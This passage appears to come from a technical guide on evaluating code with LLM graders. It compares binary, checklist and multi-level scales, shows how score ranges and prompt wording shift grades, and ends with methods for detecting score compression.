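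Binary verdicts can also hide instability in the underlying ratings. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured how much the wording of a prompt changed five-point ratings of a text's coherence. Converting the ratings to pass (4 or 5) and fail removed 58.6% of the effect. The underlying ratings had changed just as much, but most of the changes didn't cross the boundary between 3 and 4.

### Raw agreement falls as categories are added

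Suppose two raters ignore the code and choose among *k* categories at random, using each equally often. The probability that both choose a particular category is (1/k)², and there are *k* categories in which they can match, so:

pₑ = k × (1/k)² = 1/k

Random agreement is therefore 50% with two categories, 33% with three and 20% with five. The last column of this table gives the raw agreement that corresponds to the same Cohen's kappa, 0.6, on each scale:

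| Categories | Random agreement | Raw agreement when κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 33% | 73% |
| 5 | 20% | 68% |
| 10 | 10% | 64% |

A grader that matches an expert on 75% of pass/fail verdicts is halfway from chance to perfect agreement, while one that matches on 75% of five-level scores is about 69% of the way. The two graders look equally good if only the raw percentages are compared.

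These values apply when all levels of a scale are used equally often, and they are higher when one category dominates. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it also depends on the number of levels, as the previous section showed.

Chance often explains only a small part of the difference in agreement between shorter and longer scales. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how chatbots use long-term memories, had three models grade 30 samples on scales of several lengths. All three gave the same score to 40% of the samples on a five-point scale and to 13% on a ten-point one. Three raters scoring at random would all match 4% of the time on the five-point scale and 1% on the ten-point one, so chance explains about 3 points of the 27-point drop. However, with only 30 samples, that drop is from 12 matches to 4.

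### Does partial credit only add ambiguity?

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for binary grading, though it covers research reports rather than code. Nine experts and three LLM graders assessed 303 reports against detailed criteria, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between the grader and the experts with macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each category. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the grader's uses of a category that the experts confirm, and recall, the share of the experts' uses that the grader reproduces. Macro F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 with two categories and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. They conclude that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

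The figures don't establish this, because nobody asked the graders a separate yes/no question. The researchers made the binary verdicts by counting every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". Merging two categories can't undo a match, but it turns some mismatches into matches. An invented set of 100 criteria shows how large the effect can be:

| | Grader: satisfied | Grader: partial | Grader: not satisfied | Total |
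|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: satisfied | 37 | 8 | 5 | 50 |
| Experts: partial | 8 | 5 | 7 | 20 |
| Experts: not satisfied | 5 | 7 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 20 | 30 | 100 |

The F1 values for the three categories are 0.74, 0.25 and 0.60, which average 0.53. Merging the last two categories leaves two categories, each with an F1 of 0.74. The merge alone raises average F1 by 0.21, which is about the size of the real difference.

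The middle category is also informative in this example, despite its F1 of 0.25. The experts consider a criterion satisfied in 74% of the cases that the grader marks as satisfied, 40% of those it marks as partial and 17% of those it marks as not satisfied. The binary version merges the last two groups. Macro F1 does not capture the benefit of separating them, because it treats marking a satisfied criterion as "partial" as no better than marking it as "not satisfied".

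Random guessing also accounts for some of the gap. When all categories are used equally often, it gives a macro F1 of 0.5 with two categories and 0.33 with three. If chance counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1, the average results of 0.73 and 0.55 become 0.46 and 0.32. The gap shrinks only from 0.19 to 0.14, so graders probably do have difficulty matching expert judgments of partial satisfaction.

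Another result also favors Sharma and colleagues. Partial credit raised the scores of the three research agents they tested by 6 to 8 percentage points but didn't change their order, although the order of only three agents had little room to change. The text of the criteria mattered as much as the third category. When a language model expanded and rephrased the criteria, binary macro F1 fell by about 0.2.

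In a study closer to software, adding a third category lowered agreement much less. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests coding agents on finding and repairing flaws in design proposals for projects such as Linux and Kubernetes. Three models each judge every answer three times against criteria drawn from the maintainers' discussion. Across 39,698 answer-criterion pairs, Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among more than two raters, was 0.836 for binary verdicts and 0.819 for ternary ones. All nine judgments matched on 85.8% of the pairs with binary verdicts and 81.5% with ternary ones.

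The third category in *SLR-Eval* marks answers that contradict the criterion, not answers that partly meet it. Contradicting a requirement is a different kind of failure from overlooking it, so the two are easier to tell apart than partly and fully meeting it. Contradictions were also rare, at most 2.1 per task for any agent out of about 30 criteria, so the new category had little room to lower agreement. The kappas also measure agreement among language models, not with experts. *SLR-Eval* therefore shows that a third category need not make grading inconsistent, but it does not show the same for partial credit.

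A more relevant case is *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which grades answers to biomedical questions as "met", "partial" or "not met". The Spearman correlation between LLM graders was 0.82 with this scheme and 0.35 with free scores on a few broad qualities. *OpenBioRQ* attributes the higher agreement to the fixed list of criteria for each question, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of partial credit. The result does show that graders can give partial credit and still rank answers consistently. For code, "partial" would need a definition as concrete as those of the other two categories, such as "correct for ordinary input but fails on an empty list".

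### Building a scale out of yes/no answers

A checklist has some of the advantages of both pass/fail and multi-level grading. The grader makes one pass/fail decision per item, and ten equally weighted items give eleven possible totals. The total is ordinal at best, since two patches that score 7 out of 10 may have failed different items.

*SLR-Eval* arranges its items in a tree. Each item and group has a weight from 1 to 3, and a group's score is the weighted average of its members. A contradicted item counts as −1. An item's influence is the product of its shares at every level of the tree, so a vital item in a minor group may have little effect on the score. For example, an item with half the weight of its group, in a group with a fifth of the total weight, determines only 10% of the score.

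*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) uses expert-written checklists for 284 tasks in which agents answer questions about a codebase, write tests or restructure code without changing its behavior. The checklists average between 10 and 18 items, depending on the type of task. Only the must-have items decide whether a solution passes, and the rest describe its quality.

For SWE Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers five times. It gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of items, and the average kappa between runs was 0.98. Against 200 human verdicts, kappa was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Opus 4.5. Agreement with humans matters more than agreement between runs, because a grader can make the same mistake five times. In *SLR-Eval*, two human reviewers had a kappa of 0.75 with each other, and single LLM judgments had an average kappa of 0.74 with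 those reviewers, so high agreement on separate items is not limited to one benchmark.

The stability of checklist scores depends on keeping the checklist fixed. In the study by Gerek and colleagues, the grader changed its verdict on 4.8% of items over five runs with the same checklist. When a model wrote a new checklist for the same task, the same patch's score changed by 0.11 on average. Scores from different checklists are therefore hard to compare, even if every item is a yes/no question.

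Several items can also depend on the same piece of code. One task in that study asked for a new default setting in Django, a Python web framework. Four patches made the same effective one-line change and nothing else, yet three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24. Several items depended on that line, so a single misreading could remove most of a patch's score.

### When nine out of ten is a failure

Suppose a ten-item checklist has one item for whether the program returns the right result and nine minor items for details such as names, comments and file placement. Patch X meets all nine minor items but does not work, while Patch Y works but misses three of them.

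| Scoring rule | Patch X (does not work) | Patch Y (works) |
|---|---|---|
| All items count equally | 9/10 = 0.90 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Functional item has weight 3, others 1 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Functional item has weight 9, others 1 | 9/18 = 0.50 | 15/18 = 0.83 |
| Functional item is mandatory, all count equally | 0 | 7/10 = 0.70 |

With equal weights, the broken patch wins easily. A weight of 3, the highest that Gerek and colleagues allow, only produces a tie. Large enough weights can fix the order, but X still gets half the marks for a program nobody can use. A mandatory item, like the blockers in FrontierCode, removes the problem.

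Calling a criterion mandatory has no effect unless the scoring rule enforces it. Sharma and colleagues treat criteria with weights of 4 or 5 as mandatory, but their score is still a weighted sum. As they point out, a report that scores 60% might have dangerous gaps or might only lack polish.

Gerek and colleagues found that 17.9% of failing patches scored at least as high on a checklist as the average passing patch. One likely cause is items about collateral damage, such as unrelated edits or weakened tests, because a patch can avoid this damage without fixing the bug. The probability that a passing patch outscored a failing one for the same task, counting ties as half, was 0.58 on those items alone and 0.83 on the full checklist (chance is 0.5). But some of the high scores were deserved. In one task, nine patches that stopped a reported crash scored 1.0 and failed only because the test checked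 for a return value that the task had never mentioned.

Mandatory items don't help when the grader overlooks the fault. One patch to Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, scored 0.943 even though a badly indented line prevented the code from loading. A syntax check would have caught the error, so a checklist works better alongside such checks than in place of them.

Too many mandatory items have the opposite effect and cause good work to fail. If ten items each wrongly fail 5% of good work and their errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of good work passes all ten. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, observed this effect on cloud security reports. With one model-written checklist, 5.6% of correct reports passed when every item was mandatory, and 69.4% passed when a single "no" was allowed, based on the same grader answers. It is best to make an item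 mandatory only if failing it would be enough for a reviewer to reject the code.

### Matching the format to the question

*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses both formats in one review. Coding agents build whole programs from written requirements, and an LLM grader gives continuous scores for qualities such as readability but yes/no verdicts on whether a submission breaks an explicit rule. This division is sensible because a rule such as a ban on a certain library already defines what counts as a violation, while nothing in the task defines the point at which code becomes readable.

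The rule verdicts matched the human reviewers' majority verdict with an accuracy of 0.852 and a kappa of 0.710. These figures imply chance agreement of about 49%, so the accuracy wasn't due to one verdict being much more common than the other. Lu and colleagues describe the correlation between the LLM's readability scores and the human averages as strong. These results don't show which format works better, because the two formats were used for different questions and a correlation doesn't reveal whether the LLM is consistently harsher or more lenient than humans.

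In ProjDevBench, rule verdicts have a limited effect on the final score because tests make up 80% of it and code review only 20%. A program that passed every test by using a forbidden library would get 80 points out of 100 even with a review score of zero, which is more than the best system's average of 77.85.

Coarser categories can also make a grader agree more closely with people when its fine scores are unreliable. In *How Effective Are LLM-Implemented Autograders for Programming Assignments Compared to Human Graders?*, Lewis and Chen tested a Java coursework grader based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. For each criterion, the model first answers yes or no. A "no" earns no points. After a "yes", the model rates quality and how much of the criterion the student addressed, each from 1 to 3. The program converts the sum to a score from 0 to 100.

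Kendall's τ between the model's original scores and those of four human graders ranged from 0.15 to 0.26, with an average of 0.20. After Lewis and Chen converted all scores to the letters A, B, C, D and F, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.49, with an average of 0.44. Agreement also rose for every pair of humans, from an average of 0.28 to 0.43, so after the conversion the model agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed with each other.

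Here too, the letter grades were converted from numerical scores, so the study does not show that a model asked for a letter would grade better. The conversion removes many small disagreements, such as 82 against 87, but keeps those that cross a grade boundary, such as 89 against 90. The lost detail does not matter for a course that reports only letters, but it is needed to choose the best of several similar programs.

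### Direct comparisons are scarce

Very few studies have the same grader assess the same code both on a Likert-style scale and with separate yes/no questions, then compare both sets of results with the same experts' judgments. Most of the evidence comes from merging the levels of existing scores, or from experiments that change several things at once. For health advice, for example, *RubricsTree* (2026) reports a kappa with medical experts of 0.79 for a tree of yes/no criteria and 0.43 for overall scores. But the tree also specified in detail what the grader should look for, which may explain most of the gain.

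The security-report experiment by Asgari and colleagues better separates the effect of what the checks require from the effect of the answer format. The grader received the same six hand-written checks as a yes/no list, as one paragraph for an overall verdict, and as six ratings from 1 to 5 with a pass at 4 or above. It passed 95.8%, 97.9% and 95.8% of correct reports, respectively, and rejected every flawed one in all three formats. With twelve model-written checks, it passed only 4.2%, 4.2% and 8.3% of the same correct reports, mostly because the checks required content that the task had not asked for. The pass rate for correct reports depended far more on what the checks required than on whether the grader answered with yes/no or a number.

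Format had a larger effect in two other conditions. On human-labeled answers based on source texts, a grader passed 41% of faithful answers when it was given ten checks as a yes/no list with every item mandatory, and 75% when it was given the same checks as a single paragraph. Apparently, the grader could pass an answer despite one doubtful point when it judged the answer as a whole. When Asgari and colleagues replaced the specific checks with a general 1-to-5 scale and required a 5 to pass, three Claude models passed 12.5%, 56.2% and 79.2% of the correct security reports. With yes/no verdicts on the hand-written checks, the same models' pass rates had differed by only a few points.

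For code, the nearest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who split their 0-to-5 scale into yes/no tasks at different boundaries. LLM graders did best where the boundary was objectively verifiable, such as whether a program performs its intended function. They did worst at picking out high-quality code among working programs. Simple rule-based metrics did better on that task, though their Matthews correlation was only 0.25 to 0.33. A yes/no verdict on whether code works can therefore be much more reliable than one on whether it is well written, and adding levels at the top of a scale requires these graders to make the distinction they make least well.

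## How the number range and the wording of the prompt move scores

A developer who chooses a scale with several levels also has to number the levels and write the grading instructions. Both choices affect the grade, though ideally neither would, because the code under review stays the same. The size of the effect depends on the grader, the task and the range.

### One set of programs, thirteen ranges

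Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested the range on its own. GPT-5-mini answered questions from several benchmarks and then graded its own answers on thirteen ranges. Some were ordinary, such as 0 to 10, and some were odd, such as −3.7 to 8.9. Only the two endpoints in the prompt changed. The grader had to consider correctness, completeness and quality, then return one number with no explanation. The prompt did not describe any of the levels. Kim and colleagues converted all scores to a common scale from 0 to 100:

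normalized score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

One benchmark was LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, with 175 solutions to grade. These are the results for seven of the ranges:

| Range | Mean normalized score | Programs more than 10 points from their 0-to-5 score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 85.1 | n/a |
| 0 to 1 | 84.6 | 9.7% |
| 0 to 10 | 82.9 | 8.0% |
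| 0 to 100 | 84.1 | 5.7% |
| 0 to 1000 | 81.3 | 10.3% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 79.4 | 19.4% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 80.8 | 19.4% |

Rounding does not explain the 14 programs (8.0%) whose scores moved when the range changed from 0–5 to 0–10. If the grader had rounded one underlying judgment to the nearest whole number on each scale, the two results could differ by at most 10 points. But some of the 14 may have moved by chance. Kim and colleagues set the grader's randomness to its minimum, but they report no second run on the same range, and graders can vary even at that setting. The experiment also has no expert scores for these programs, so it does not show whether 85.1 or 79.4 is more accurate.

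The range from 0.3 to 0.7 probably does badly because it is so short. A step of 0.1 looks small but covers a quarter of the range, so a grader that answers 0.6 instead of 0.7 takes away 25 points.

Kim and colleagues also found that tasks with checkable answers were less sensitive to the range. On mathematics, science and code, an average of 11.8% of scores moved by more than 10 points across the twelve alternatives to 0–5, against 19.9% on four benchmarks that they consider more dependent on judgment. The contrast depends partly on how they sorted the benchmarks. IFEval, which tests whether an answer obeys explicit constraints, was the most sensitive of the four, at 26.0%. Counting it as checkable would change the averages to 14.6% and 17.9%. The result still gives some reason to expect that scores for readability or design depend more on the range than scores for correctness do, but the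 experiment did not grade code for those qualities separately.

### Odd endpoints and how to repair them

The largest effects came from ranges that end just above a familiar number. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini's most common score was 7.0, which it gave to 58.5% of answers across six benchmarks. Converted to a 0–100 scale, 7.0 becomes 100 × 0.8/1.0 = 80, so many answers that would have had full marks on an ordinary scale scored 80 instead of 100. On LiveCodeBench, 91.4% of programs ended up more than 10 points from their score on 0–100, compared with 14.3% on the equally wide range from 6.0 to 7.0.

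An odd endpoint has little effect on scores if a familiar number lies close to it. On a range from 1.3 to 2.04, the grader often answered 2.0, which converts to 95 out of 100, and the scores of only 9.7% of the LiveCodeBench programs moved by more than 10 points.

Ranges that few people would use to grade code, such as 6.2 to 7.2, are a good test of possible remedies. Kim and colleagues added an instruction to give the maximum for a fully correct answer, the minimum for a completely incorrect one and values in between for partly correct ones. With this instruction, the share of LiveCodeBench programs whose 6.2-to-7.2 score was more than 10 points from their 0-to-5 score fell from 93.7% to 28.6%. Listing the permitted values (6.2, 6.3 and so on) only cut it to 81.1%. Explaining what the top score meant apparently helped the grader more than listing the numbers it could use. On the 0.74-to-1.48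 range, where the problem was smaller, explaining the scores reduced the share from 19.4% to 12.6% and listing the values reduced it to 15.4%.

Stronger graders were generally steadier. Kim and colleagues compared seventeen models on science and mathematics questions, again without code, and measured the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points between the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scales. It was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4, 22.7% for GPT-5-mini and 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Large models were not always steady. The share was 94.0% for Llama 3.1 70B, and in the Qwen3 family the 8B model was steadier than the 32B one (15.7% against 21.0%).

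When Kim and colleagues translated the grading instructions into Korean but left the answers in English, the share of LiveCodeBench programs that moved between the same two ranges rose from 19.4% to 47.4%.

### Is 0 to 5 the best range?

To find out which scoring range is best, Li and colleagues compared scores from six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with scores from twelve graduate students. The students and models scored the same 150 items on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and the students used the three ranges in random order. The items, none of which was code, came in equal numbers from six benchmarks on chat answers, summaries, sentence similarity, toxic language, moral choices and truthfulness.

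The following figures compare the students' mean score for each item with the models' mean score:

| Range | Intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) | Normalized mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.111 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.122 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.115 |

Li and colleagues conclude that agreement is highest on the 0–5 scale. This was true for these items taken together, but agreement was only 0.013 higher than on the 0–100 scale, and they give no confidence interval for the difference. Raising Gemini's randomness setting from 0.7 to 1.0 had a larger effect, increasing its agreement with the students on the 0–100 scale from 0.704 to 0.784.

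The best range also varied with the task. It was 0–10 for chat answers (0.570, against 0.517 on 0–5) and 0–100 for sentence similarity (0.928 against 0.905). The best range for code may therefore differ from both.

The poor result for 0–10 may come partly from the students, whose scores also changed with the range. The six students, all men, agreed with one another less on 0–10 than on 0–5 (0.836 against 0.904), whereas the models agreed with one another slightly better on 0–10 than on either other range. The ranges might therefore rank differently with another group of raters.

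Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every range, so a rater could give 3.7 out of 5. We can therefore learn little from their experiment about how the number of levels affects scores. A code grader that returns whole numbers has 6 levels on 0–5 and 101 on 0–100, a much bigger difference than in their experiment. For a new code grader, 0–5 is a reasonable default, mainly because six levels are few enough to define one by one. These results are not a good reason to replace a 0–100 grader that already agrees well with reviewers.

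### A scale ten times finer for Java assignments

The nearest test on code is a small study by Memon and Mohamed (2025), *Evaluating Generative AI for CS1 Code Grading*. GPT-4 graded short Java programs like those students write in a first programming course. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the programs at three levels of quality. GPT-4 used the instructor's 10-point rubric and a 100-point version, whose scores Memon and Mohamed divided by ten. It also graded in two ways. In the direct method, it applied the rubric to the code. In the reverse method, it first repaired the code and then deducted points for the repairs. Teaching assistants supplied the reference scores.

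| Mean score out of 10 | Poor code | Moderate code | Good code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assistants | 2.27 | 5.68 | 7.83 |
| Direct, 10 points | 3.20 | 6.12 | 7.54 |
| Direct, 100 points | 3.94 | 6.21 | 7.81 |
| Reverse, 10 points | 4.25 | 6.73 | 8.99 |
| Reverse, 100 points | 5.74 | 7.37 | 9.05 |

On the finer scale, average scores were further from the assistants' in five of six comparisons, although Memon and Mohamed write that it brought both methods closer. The exception was good code under the direct method. The gap grew most for poor code, from 0.93 to 1.67 points with the direct method and from 1.98 to 3.47 with the reverse method. Individual scores may have behaved differently, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

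GPT-4's scores were also more compressed on the finer scale. The assistants' averages for poor and good code were 5.56 points apart. With the direct method, GPT-4's averages were 4.34 points apart on the 10-point scale and 3.87 on the 100-point scale. With the reverse method, the gaps were 4.74 and 3.31. All four combinations of scale and method still put the three groups in the right order.

The range may not have caused this. Memon and Mohamed expanded each item to make the 100-point rubric, so the instructions changed along with the range. They also used synthetic single-function programs and a grader from 2023. The study is a reason to doubt that a scale with more points makes grading more accurate, but it is not conclusive.

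### Two ways of asking the same question

A grader can change its score between two runs of the same prompt, so a change after rewording is weak evidence that the wording caused it. *JudgeSense* therefore sends each item to the grader four times, twice with each of two wordings of the instruction. It measures the effect of rewording as the grader's agreement across the two wordings minus its agreement between runs of the same wording.

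The benchmark has 880 items and covers 25 graders, but it contains no code. Its rewordings are mild. For example, one pair of instructions reads "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", each followed by a request for a yes or no. On average, such rewording lowered exact agreement by 18.1 percentage points for ratings of a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, compared with 5.7 points for yes/no verdicts on facts, 4.5 for choosing the better of two answers and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages.

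Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, repeated its own coherence rating 99.8% of the time but gave the same rating under both wordings only 79.2% of the time. Across all the graders, median exact agreement on coherence was 0.76 and median quadratic weighted kappa was 0.82, which suggests that ratings that changed usually moved by only one level, though that can still move a patch across a cut-off.

A grader can show a small loss and still be unstable. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only 5.4 points on coherence, but it repeated its own rating just 67% of the time, so its consistency had little room to fall. *JudgeSense* leaves results out of its averages when self-agreement is below 90%.

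The software around the grader also affects how consistently it scores. When Haiku rated the same summaries inside an agent framework, which sent them in batches of fifty, its agreement with itself fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. Anyone who plans to run a code grader inside such a framework should test it there.

No independent reader checked that the paired instructions in *JudgeSense* ask for the same judgment, so some of the loss may reflect slight differences in meaning.

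### Notes about the code that should not matter

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had graders choose the correct one of two candidate answers to a coding task. The 5,352 pairs covered writing programs, repairing programs and writing unit tests. Zhao and colleagues left the candidates unchanged but added a short description of one or both to the prompt, such as a statement that a well-known model had produced the first. They tested eleven such descriptions on Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and a GPT model whose version they do not specify.

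These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on writing programs:

| Note about the first answer | Accuracy when the first answer is correct | Accuracy when the second answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 92.6% | 8.4% |
| Extended, highly detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% |

With the note about tone, the grader chose the first answer about 92% of the time, whether or not it was correct. Averaged over both positions, its accuracy was between 50% and 53% in all three rows, barely above chance. The model could hardly tell the programs apart, so the note largely determined its choice.

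The GPT model was much more accurate but still sensitive to the notes. On unit tests, it chose the correct answer 77.5% of the time without a note and 62.5% of the time when a note attributed that answer to AlphaCode2, a well-known coding model. At least 15% of its verdicts therefore changed. On program repair, a note that called the correct answer a refined revision raised accuracy from 82.9% to 92.5%, but this does not mean GPT's judgment improved. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT only with the correct answer in first place, and the same note on a wrong answer might have lowered accuracy by as much.

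On unit tests, a note about rich formatting raised GPT's agreement with itself from 69.9% to 81.6%, while its accuracy fell to 61.0%. Repeating the run would not have exposed the drop in accuracy, because the note made GPT's errors more repeatable.

The figures for Qwen3-4B need more caution because the model returned a usable verdict for only 44% of the pairs. Zhao and colleagues exclude the rest when calculating its accuracy, so two accuracy figures may be based on different sets of pairs.

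These notes do more than reword the prompt, since "refined" and "well-known model" sound like evidence about the code. Real grading prompts can contain similar information in commit messages, file headers and the agent's own account of its work. A developer can remove most of it before the grader sees the code, as Raghavendra and colleagues did when they withheld their agent's reasoning.

### A reversed criterion and an unchanged verdict

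A grader should ignore irrelevant changes to the prompt but respond to relevant ones. Stability under rewording is not enough, because a program that always answered 4 would have it too. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested the response to relevant changes, using medical advice rather than code and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the grader. They took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by clinicians, and had another small model, Mistral-7B, reverse one criterion for each. The answer under review stayed the same, so a verdict of "satisfied" should have become "violated", and vice versa.

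The verdict changed as it should in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32.2% for answers written by Llama. The grader returned "violated" both times in 82.4% of the Gemma cases and 64.7% of the Llama cases.

Some of these unchanged verdicts may be right. If the original criterion is "names the correct dose" and the reversed one is "names an incorrect dose", an answer that names no dose meets neither. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the reversed criteria by hand, but they do not report how many pairs allow an answer to meet neither criterion.

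They also kept the criterion fixed and changed the response, using one written to satisfy the criterion and one written to violate it. The verdict changed correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs, changed in the wrong direction in 17.8% and stayed the same in 44.4%. Some of these errors, too, could be due to responses that did not satisfy or violate the criterion as intended. Still, the two experiments together make it likely that the criterion's requirements often had little effect on this grader's verdicts. The grader is a small model, and the result does not carry over to the strongest graders.

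The test is easy to adapt to code because exact opposites are simple to write. For the function `sum_up_to` from the first section, exactly one of the statements "returns 0 for a limit of 0" and "does not return 0 for a limit of 0" is true. A grader that accepts both or rejects both has made an error, which people can detect without an expert's score.

### Shifts and reorderings

Like a severe or lenient grader, a new prompt that moves every score equally leaves a ranking intact, while one that reorders the items damages it. Suppose a grader scores eight patches from 0 to 5 with prompt A, scores them again with the same prompt, and then scores them with two reworded prompts, B and C:

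| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean shift | Spearman's ρ with first run | Exact agreement with first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, first run | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Prompt A, second run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.90 | 75% |
| Prompt B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Prompt C | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.59 | 12.5% |

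Prompt B only makes the grader stricter. Prompt C produces the same number of patches at each score level as prompt A, and so the same mean, but it changes which patches score highest.

With a cut-off of 4, three patches pass under prompt A and one passes under prompt B. Three also pass under prompt C, but they include patch 3 instead of patch 7. Score shifts also make comparisons unreliable between studies that used different prompts or ranges.

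The evidence suggests that changing the number range mostly raises or lowers scores without changing how models rank. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade eight models on mathematics and chat questions, using six ranges. On the chat questions, changing the range lowered the average score by as much as 9.8 points, but the order of the eight models never changed. A study of mathematics grading also found that different prompts changed the level of the scores but hardly their order. However, the eight models were easy to rank because their average scores on the chat questions were far apart, from 42 to 96 on the 0-to-5 scale. Two coding agents one point apart could well swap ranks. Scores for single items are also less stable than averages over hundreds of them, and Kim and colleagues do not report how well the order of individual programs held up.

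By contrast, each verdict in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues compares two candidates, so every changed verdict is a reordering. The coherence scores in *JudgeSense* count any change as a disagreement, as in the last column of the table above, so they do not show how much of the 18-point loss would affect a ranking.

### A robustness check

A developer can measure both effects before relying on a code grader:

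1. Collect about 100 patches that resemble the grader's real workload, and make sure that weak ones are among them.
2. Write three to five prompts that request the same judgment. Change the phrasing and the order of the criteria, and include a second number range if the choice of range is still open. Have a colleague confirm that the meaning of each level is the same in all of them.
3. Run every prompt on every patch, and run one prompt twice. Use the same model, settings and surrounding software as in production.
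4. Compare each prompt with the first one. Report the mean shift, divided by the length of the scale if the ranges differ, and Spearman's ρ. Report both figures for the repeated run as well.
5. Count the patches that cross the cut-off. If the grader will compare agents or models, rank them under each prompt and count the pairs that change places.
6. Add a few pairs of opposite criteria, or patches with a known fault and their corrected versions, to confirm that the scores change when they should.

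The repeated run shows how much of the change is noise. In the example above, the grader gets a ρ of 0.90 when the wording stays the same, so only prompt C, at 0.59, raises concern about the ranking. Eight patches are far too few for a firm conclusion, but 100 are usually enough to detect a shift that matters. With 100 patches, if the differences between two prompts have a standard deviation of 0.8 levels, the 95% confidence interval for the mean shift is about ±0.16 levels.

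If a change to the prompt shifts the scores but leaves the patches in the same order, the developer can keep the prompt and choose a new cut-off, or define the levels more concretely. If the change reorders the patches, no new cut-off will help. The developer then needs to compare each prompt's scores with expert scores and keep the prompt that orders the patches best, or average the scores from several prompts to reduce the effect of any one wording.

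## Where scores bunch on the scale, and why

Changing the prompt can shift every score, and scores from a single prompt can also bunch in one part of the scale. Studies of LLM graders report bunching near the top, near the bottom and in the middle, and the same model can bunch its scores in different places on different tasks.

Scores can correctly bunch at the top of the scale if the code is good. In one programming course discussed below, teachers gave full marks to 63% of answers, so doing the same would not by itself make a grader lenient. Whether the bunching is an error depends on how experts distribute their scores over the same items.

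### Signs of compression

The first check is to draw a histogram of the grader's scores beside one of the experts' scores. Several statistics then summarize the difference. The ratio of the two standard deviations compares how widely the grader and the experts spread their scores. The share of items at the top level shows a ceiling effect, in which so many scores are at or near the maximum that better and worse items look alike. The tie rate is the share of item pairs with equal scores.

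The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the average number of levels by which scores would have to move to turn one histogram into the other. On a scale with K levels, with G_k and E_k for the grader's and the experts' shares of items at or below level k:

EMD = |G₁ − E₁| + |G₂ − E₂| + … + |G_K − E_K|

The slope of the grader's scores on the experts' scores shows how far the grader's score rises, on average, when the experts' score rises by one level. With r for Pearson's correlation and s for a standard deviation:

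slope = covariance / experts' variance = r × (s_grader / s_experts)

The table shows these measures for the three graders that scored five programs in the first section and for the grader that scored the ten patches in the second. The experts' values are in brackets.

| | Severe grader | Compressing grader | Grader without discrimination | Grader of the ten patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | +1.1 |
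| Ratio of standard deviations | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| Share at level 5 | 0% (40%) | 0% (40%) | 40% (40%) | 40% (20%) |
| Tied pairs | 20% (20%) | 20% (20%) | 20% (20%) | 36% (13%) |
| Earth mover's distance | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Slope | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.47 |

No single row reliably identifies compression. The severe grader has a large EMD and no scores at the top, yet it uses as wide a range as the experts. The grader without discrimination has a slope of 0 because its scores are unrelated to the experts', although its histogram is identical to theirs. The ratio of standard deviations is the most direct sign of compression, and the slope adds information about ordering. When the EMD equals the size of the mean difference, as it does for the severe grader and for the ten patches, the mismatch between the histograms is all in one direction.

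A slope below 1 also needs to be compared with a human slope, because disagreement alone can lower it. If two experts spread their scores equally widely but correlate at only 0.5, the slope of one expert's scores on the other's is also 0.5, though neither is compressing. The fair comparison for a grader is the slope of a held-out expert's scores on the pooled scores of the others. However, averaging several experts' scores narrows the spread of the reference, which can hide some compression in the grader.

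Rounding can also distort how scores appear to be distributed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared automatic graders with human raters on nine sets of items, mostly essays, dialogues and chatbot answers, and none of them code. The largest shortfall in high ratings was on essays by English learners, where 36.3% of the human ratings were at levels 4 and 5. Three LLM graders each put at most 4.2% of their ratings at those levels, as did Jev, a commercial classifier that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers.

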